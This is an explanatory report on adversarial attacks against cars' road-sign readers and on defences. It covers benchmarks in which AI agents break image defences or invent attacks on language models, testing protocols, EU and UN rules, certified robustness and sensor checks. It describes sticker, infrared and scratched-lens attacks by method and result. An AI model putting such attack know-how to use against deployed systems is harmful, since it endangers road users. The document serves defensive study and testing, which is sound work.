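*TARO* (2026) reports that two common purification methods had 0.0% robust accuracy under an attack from Kassis's team that makes smooth, broad changes to the picture. The attack limits how different the picture looks, not how far each pixel value moves, so this result isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. The paper's own purification method did substantially better, but the test used only 64 images, repeated three times, and other researchers have not yet tried to break the method.

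### Can AI agents do the testing?

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and other researchers said that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Carlini and Tramèr later helped measure how well AI agents could carry out such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a defence's description and code, and the agent has to produce images that get past the defence. The score is easy to check, because anyone can run the defended model on the images.

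The benchmark includes 24 defences that Google rewrote as clean, simple exercises for a self-study course, and 51 implementations from real research projects, with their clutter and missing documentation. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Good results on the exercises are also a poor guide to how a model will do on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

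Some of these defences had already fallen to published attacks, which the models might have learned about in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its results. They could run, and therefore test, the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers they selected. The rest failed to run mostly because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

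These results are old for AI research, and newer models would probably break more than 37%. *Claudini* (2026) found that agents could invent attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that developers should at least test any defence against such automated attacks. There is no comparable result for image defences yet. If agents become good at breaking them, developers will seriously test more defences before anyone relies on them, but attackers will have the same agents. For now, the agents need a defence's source code, so they are more useful to a carmaker than to an attacker at the roadside.

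### Right once, or right every time?

Testers can also overestimate a system by asking each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 simple questions, many about pictures, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and nobody altered the pictures to deceive the models.

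The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counts a family of four question variants only if the model answers every variant correctly on all four tries. Models with similar single-try scores can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

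If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 tries would succeed only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the errors cluster. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

The consistent errors are more useful to an attacker, who could find one and reuse it. Some are shared between models. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. This resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between models, except that no one designed the picture to cause these shared errors.

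About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. Letting a model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

The exam is weak evidence of how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they were given, after the team had removed the ones that people found hard. A car's sign reader is a different kind of system, but the same arithmetic applies to it. If it reads each sign correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of reading 100 signs without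 a mistake.

### How to test a sign reader

A sound test starts with a written threat model, then moves from cheap experiments on many images to expensive ones on a few signs. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what would count as success. For a system that reads road signs, the attacker might be someone at the roadside who can put something on a sign or shine a light at it, can't touch the car, and wants the system to report a higher speed limit. The threat model should also cover crude methods such as removing the sign. Writing this down first stops the tester from redefining success afterwards, but the test will miss any attacker nobody thought of.

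The results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the choice of attacks. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the most harmful attack each time, the models did worse than random guessing. A good average across attacks therefore offers little reassurance, because an attacker will use the one that works.

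Digital attacks come next, and here a manufacturer has an advantage over outside researchers because it owns the model's weights. It can run white-box attacks on thousands of images overnight, and it should attack the whole chain, including resizing and any filters, not just the network. AutoAttack is a reasonable start for the classifier, followed by adaptive attacks and the checks for misleading gradients. Detectors need separate attacks, some that hide real objects and some that make the detector report objects that aren't there. These tests find weak spots quickly, but they can't show which attacks would still work when printed and seen through a camera. The results also include some failures that no one at the roadside could cause.

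The tester then prints or projects the most successful perturbations and films them at a range of distances, angles and light levels on private ground. Every session should include an unaltered sign for comparison, and ideally a sign with a random pattern of the same size and colours. The unaltered sign helps the tester distinguish an attack from ordinary poor performance, and the random pattern helps show whether any sticker would have had the same effect. The tester should report results separately for each distance, and for every printed sign rather than only the best ones. This stage doesn't test anything the car does after detection, such as remembering signs and checking them against a map.

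Only trials with the whole vehicle can cover that, because success per image and success over a whole approach can be very different. The tester drives the full approach on a closed track and records what the car displays or does. The difficulty is the number of runs. Three failed attacks in a row, which is what Wang's team had time for with each combination on production cars, only rule out an attack success rate above 63% per approach, with 95% confidence:

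$$(1-0.63)^3\approx 0.05$$

Ruling out an attack success rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 failed attacks in a row, for one pattern, one car and one set of conditions. Few teams can run that many trials for more than a handful of patterns, so they have to choose those patterns well in the earlier stages of testing. Track speeds may also be too low to show what would happen on a real road.

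After each fix, the tester has to start again from the digital attacks. Rerunning the old adversarial examples can catch mistakes that return, but it's a weak test of the fix because those examples were made for the old model, so the tester has to redesign the attack for the new one. The k-winners-take-all case shows why the tester should also compare the fixed system with the system without the fix, which may turn out to be better. The tester also needs to check performance on ordinary signs. A software update that replaces the model needs the same retesting, even if it wasn't meant as a security fix. Retesting can't cover attacks that are developed later.

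### What do law and standards require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the most explicit legal requirement, obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must protect against tampered training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, and the article mentions adversarial examples by name. It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or specify which attacks to test against. *Auto-ART* cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues, who found legal difficulties in turning the article's terms into technical standards.

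The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act leaves cars to the EU's existing vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

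Vehicle approval in the EU and many other countries relies on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, test whether the protections work, and keep monitoring for new attacks after the cars are sold. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, and the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. An approval authority could reasonably ask about adversarial road signs under this heading, but the regulation doesn't specify a test for them.

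UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane under limited conditions. It requires that cyberattacks not impair the system and refers to Regulation 155 for the evidence. UN negotiators had planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in 2026.

Engineers also work to voluntary standards, which can still matter in court or in a contract. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but a function isn't good enough, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. It leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division is awkward for sign-reading systems because graffiti that confuses the camera by accident falls under ISO 21448 while the same marks made to mislead it fall under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the car makes the same mistake. A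 manufacturer with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that one of them tests for it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences, which helps them write threat models, but it isn't a test that a product can pass.

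## Which protections give guarantees or work outside the model?

A mathematical proof can cover every change to an image within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Current proofs have limits too narrow to cover most of the ways someone can alter a road sign. Protections outside the model, such as a map or another kind of sensor, lack such proofs, but some stop attacks that no current proof covers.

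### Voting on noisy copies

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer on a given input. Randomised smoothing was the first method to provide it for ImageNet photographs. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary classifier and outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a perturbation can't change this label if its size is below

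$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

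If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the winning label gets 99% of the votes against 1% for the runner-up, then

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a short distance, so the old and new clouds overlap enough that most of the votes must stay the same. The worst possible classifier has its boundary straight across the direction of movement. Even then, the cloud must move 2.33$\sigma$, which is again 1.16, before the winning label's share falls from 99% to 50%. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds for a network of any size or design.

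A length of 1.16 is small for a photograph. An attacker who spreads it evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image can change each value by only 0.003, less than one of 255 brightness levels. A sticker that changes 1% of the values by half their range has a length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{1505} \approx 19$, nearly 17 times the limit. Common tests that let each value change by up to 8 levels allow a length of about 12.

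Stronger noise raises the limit but soon ruins the picture. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the software could certify a radius of only about $4\sigma$. A radius large enough to cover the sticker would require a $\sigma$ of almost 5, making the typical noise at each pixel nearly five times the whole brightness range.

The method is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies. They certified the right label for 49% of photographs against changes up to 0.5 in length, but for 12% against changes up to 3. The classifier used for the larger changes labelled 44% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 67% for the one used for the smaller changes. Labelling an image from 100 copies, without calculating a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the system then gave no label for 12% of ordinary photographs.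 An attacker can raise that share by altering images so that the votes nearly tie.

Two newer versions of randomized smoothing improve on the original, but neither covers stickers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classification, which improves the votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times faster by replacing sampling with a formula. The formula treats the network as linear near each image, so the strength of the guarantee presumably depends on how well that approximation holds.

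### What can formal verification prove?

Smoothing estimates the votes from a sample, so a certificate can occasionally be wrong. Cohen's team kept that risk to 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this is too high where security is critical. Formal verification removes the risk by analyzing the network's arithmetic directly.

Exact verification turns the network and the perturbation budget into a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for an allowed image that gets a different label, and if a complete search finds none, none exists. Many units either pass on their input or block it, and the solver may have to check both cases for each one, so 20 units can give about a million combinations. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 exact methods had scaled only to networks with about 100,000 units, and networks that large needed special training that limited what they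 could learn.

Methods that need less computation calculate a safe bound instead, and sometimes fail to certify an image whose label no attack can change. One of them limits how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. If the winning label leads by a margin $m$, and a change of length 1 can never reduce the lead by more than $K$, no change shorter than $m/K$ can alter the answer. Developers have to design the network so that $K$ stays small. *LipNeXt* scaled this approach to networks with a billion weights, so size is no longer the main obstacle for such networks.

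The changes a proof should cover are harder to define for road signs, because sprayed graffiti is harder to describe with a formula than a limit of 2 levels on the change in each pixel value. Each proof also covers only one image. These proofs can't show that a car will recognise every stop sign, because nobody has a formula for all pictures of stop signs.

### Certificates for stickers

An attacker with a sticker can change a few pixels completely but can't touch the rest. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, based a proof on this. Suppose the sticker, or patch, measures at most 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 32 by 32. The software blanks out a square of 9 by 9 pixels and repeats this at 36 positions, no more than 5 pixels apart in each direction. Wherever the patch is, at least one of the squares hides it completely. The classifier then labels all 36 masked images:

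1. If all 36 answers agree, the system outputs that answer.
2. If they don't, the software takes each masked image that got a minority answer and adds a second mask, at each of the 36 positions in turn. If all of the new answers match the minority answer, the system outputs it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, the system outputs the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks (666 combinations, counting a single mask as a pair with itself), a patch can't make the system output a wrong label. The mask that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels, so the classifier's label is correct and stays correct under every second mask. A wrong minority label always fails the check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

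A tester can therefore run the 666 combinations on labelled images and measure the share that pass. This share, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit on accuracy against any patch of the assumed size, so the tester doesn't need to try attacks. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, certified accuracy was 62.1%. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended model. Each image took about 0.67 seconds to process, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

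The developer has to assume a size, shape and number of patches, and the proof does not hold for a patch larger than assumed. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of a sample of 500 photographs against one square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two squares of that size.

#### When the mask hides the number

This method suits traffic signs poorly because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, whereas a dog is still recognisable with a square missing. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tried the unmodified method on German signs with two normally trained classifiers. It certified 4.8% of images with one classifier. With the other, it certified 1.7% of images and none of the 651 speed limit images.

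The team then trained the classifiers on signs with pairs of masks over them, placing more of the masks near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. When the team attacked the better classifier with real patch designs, the defended system got 85.7% of signs right, up from 74.6% with normal training, which was slightly worse than having no defence (76.6%). The patches were digital, and the team designed them against the undefended classifier, so only the certified figures cover an adaptive attacker.

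With both digits hidden, a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign. A classifier that still tells them apart must be using fragments of the digits or something unintended, such as the background. The proof still holds for the tested images either way, but the accuracy might not carry over to signs in new places.

#### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a single round of masking, which needs far fewer runs of the classifier. The masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the classifier's answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system outputs that label. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule is safe. As described, the rule would also accept a wrong label if an attacker produced it exactly six times, so the 75.5% figure needs a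 fuller proof before anyone relies on it.

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images, but on the road it isn't known whether an image already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once and can certify some answers even on patched images. When the researchers attacked 500 photographs with a 16-by-16-pixel patch, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the images that fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, can't certify any such image. Certifying the standard ImageNet test set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

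| Method and test images | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, German signs, normal training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, German signs, training with masks | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

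For the smaller 16-pixel patch, PatchCURE certified 63.5% of clean ImageNet photographs and MRCert 57.8%.

Some methods guarantee only an alarm, not the right label. This weaker guarantee is easier to prove. An older method that Xiang's team tested certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs, but when its clean accuracy matched PatchCleanser's, it certified about as many as PatchCleanser did. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests newer alarms, including on German signs. An attacker can set off such an alarm on purpose, which matters most in a car with no driver to take over.

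Detectors have weaker guarantees. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences for them also depend on a fixed size and number of patches. One such defence assumes a single patch, and *DisPatch* (2025) found that it did much worse on images with several. None of these certificates cover an infrared pattern that spans the whole sign, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the sign.

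### Other frames and the map

A car films each sign in many frames, so its software can wait until several frames in a row give the same result. This blocks short-lived errors, such as those from a brief flash. If a false sign appears at random in 10% of frames, the chance that it appears in five in a row is 1 in 100,000. But a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during a half-second wait. Waiting also helps someone who wants to hide a sign, because spoiling one frame in five is enough to restart the count.

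An informed attacker designs a pattern that works from many angles, so the wrong reading stays the same from frame to frame. In one of the infrared driving tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 162 of 163 frames. They argue that a consistency check would do little against such an attack, though they didn't test one.

A map with speed limits and stop signs gives the car information that no sticker can change. It protects best against a false high limit. If the map lists 20 km/h and the camera reads 80, a car that always takes the lower number stays at 20. But an attacker can choose a place where the map is missing or outdated, which Zimmer's team points out is common for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones.

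The opposite conflict, where the map says 80 km/h and the camera reads 20, is harder to resolve. Zimmer and colleagues expect that the car "will likely brake", but they didn't test this on a vehicle. If the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it slows to 20 km/h in under 3 seconds, and a driver close behind may hit it. If it follows the map, it may pass road workers at 80 km/h, because maps tend to lack temporary limits.

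A car could instead start to slow gently. At 1.5 metres per second squared, slowing from 80 to 20 km/h takes 11 seconds and about 150 metres. During that time the software can look for a second sign, traffic cones or other cars slowing down, and return to normal speed if it finds none of these. If the sign is real, the car enters the lower-limit zone too fast but already slowing. The attacker can still cause a needless slowdown, but that is much less dangerous than emergency braking or a missed limit.

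### Lidar, radar and a second camera

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. Both can confirm an obstacle ahead or show that a supposed obstacle is only a picture. They help little with reading signs, because they can detect a roadside board but radar can't read it and lidar isn't designed to. Lidar also costs more than a pair of cameras.

A second camera may not give a car an independent check on distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that places a scratched glass cover over one camera of a commercial stereo pair. Stereo vision needs both pictures, so the distance estimate was wrong even though the other camera had a clean cover. Adversarial training didn't help much against an adaptive attack, in which the scratch pattern was designed for the retrained model. At night, this pattern made objects seem up to 20.2% farther away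 or 33.5% closer, compared with 23.0% and 32.4% for the original model.

*DepthVanish* suggests combining stereo vision, single-camera estimates and lidar, but didn't test this. Taking the middle of three distance readings is safer than averaging them, because an attacker then has to fool two of the three sensors in the same direction. If stereo vision places a car 20 metres away while lidar and radar both place it at 10, the average is 13.3 metres but the middle value is 10. Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed their stripe attack at a system with lidar, so adding lidar may not be enough.

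### Filters and new signs

An infrared filter over the sensor would stop the infrared attacks, but it also weakens the camera in the dark and makes lane markings harder to detect. Zimmer's team notes that fitting filters to every camera would be expensive, since Tesla alone sold more than 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. A filter that moves aside at night would protect the car mainly in daylight, when the flashlight attack is already weak. Even if the filter is permanent, an attacker can still use stickers or visible light.

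The team also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the sign itself, but the film made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Road authorities could add a machine-readable code to each sign, with a digital signature that only they can produce. If the signature includes the sign's location, a forged sign fails the check, and so does a genuine one that someone has moved. But anyone can cover the code, and cars couldn't ignore signs without a code until every sign had one, including those at roadworks. The results of Saxena and colleagues suggest the simpler change of printing the speed limit in two places on the board so that a small patch can't hide both. This would still require replacing many signs and retraining the models that read them.

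### Alarms for suspicious images

Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for their own infrared attack. It uses a general image-segmentation model to count the shapes on a sign, including the attack's small squares, and raises an alarm if there are too many. On photographs from a stationary camera, it had an F1 score of 99%. F1 combines the share of attacks that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. On photographs from a moving car, the score fell to 85%, and the detector missed 25.3% of attack images.

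The team chose the alarm thresholds using the same images on which it reports these results, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images. The threshold was 22 shapes for the stationary camera but 9 for the moving one, so a car would need a rule for setting the threshold. The team reports no adaptive attack on the alarm. An attacker who knew about it could search for patterns with fewer, larger squares.

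The F1 score also depends on how common attacks are. In the moving test, 71% of the images showed an attacked sign. The alarm wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the clean images, which barely lowers the score when most images show attacks. If one image in a million showed an attack, only about one alarm in 45,000 would be real.

Two older defences that the team tried, image smoothing and adversarial training, lowered the attack's success rate from 95.2% to between 61.8% and 67.7%. Those tests used digital images, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the alarm's results on filmed signs.

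Bhupathiraju's team proposes a check for stereo vision that detects and suppresses false distances using similarity scores, which measure how well a part of one picture matches a part of the other. Several nearly equal scores are a warning sign of repeating stripes. The paper's abstract mentions no adaptive attack on the check. An attacker might try making the stripes slightly irregular so that the wrong match scores clearly best.

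Alarms for patches have a similar weakness. In an example from *DisPatch*, the defence NutNet detects two noisy-looking patches but misses one that looks natural.

### Slowing down when in doubt

When these checks disagree, the car can slow down, leave more space and alert the driver to take over. This limits the harm from any attack that the checks detect, including unforeseen ones, but not from an attack that gets past all of them. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens it by 36%.

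The main drawback is false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary signs and the car slowed each time, the driver might switch the function off. An attacker could also trigger the fallback deliberately, and if the car's only response is to stop, a cheap sticker could block a lane. A car should therefore slow in stages and stop fully only when it also detects an obstacle or can no longer see the road.
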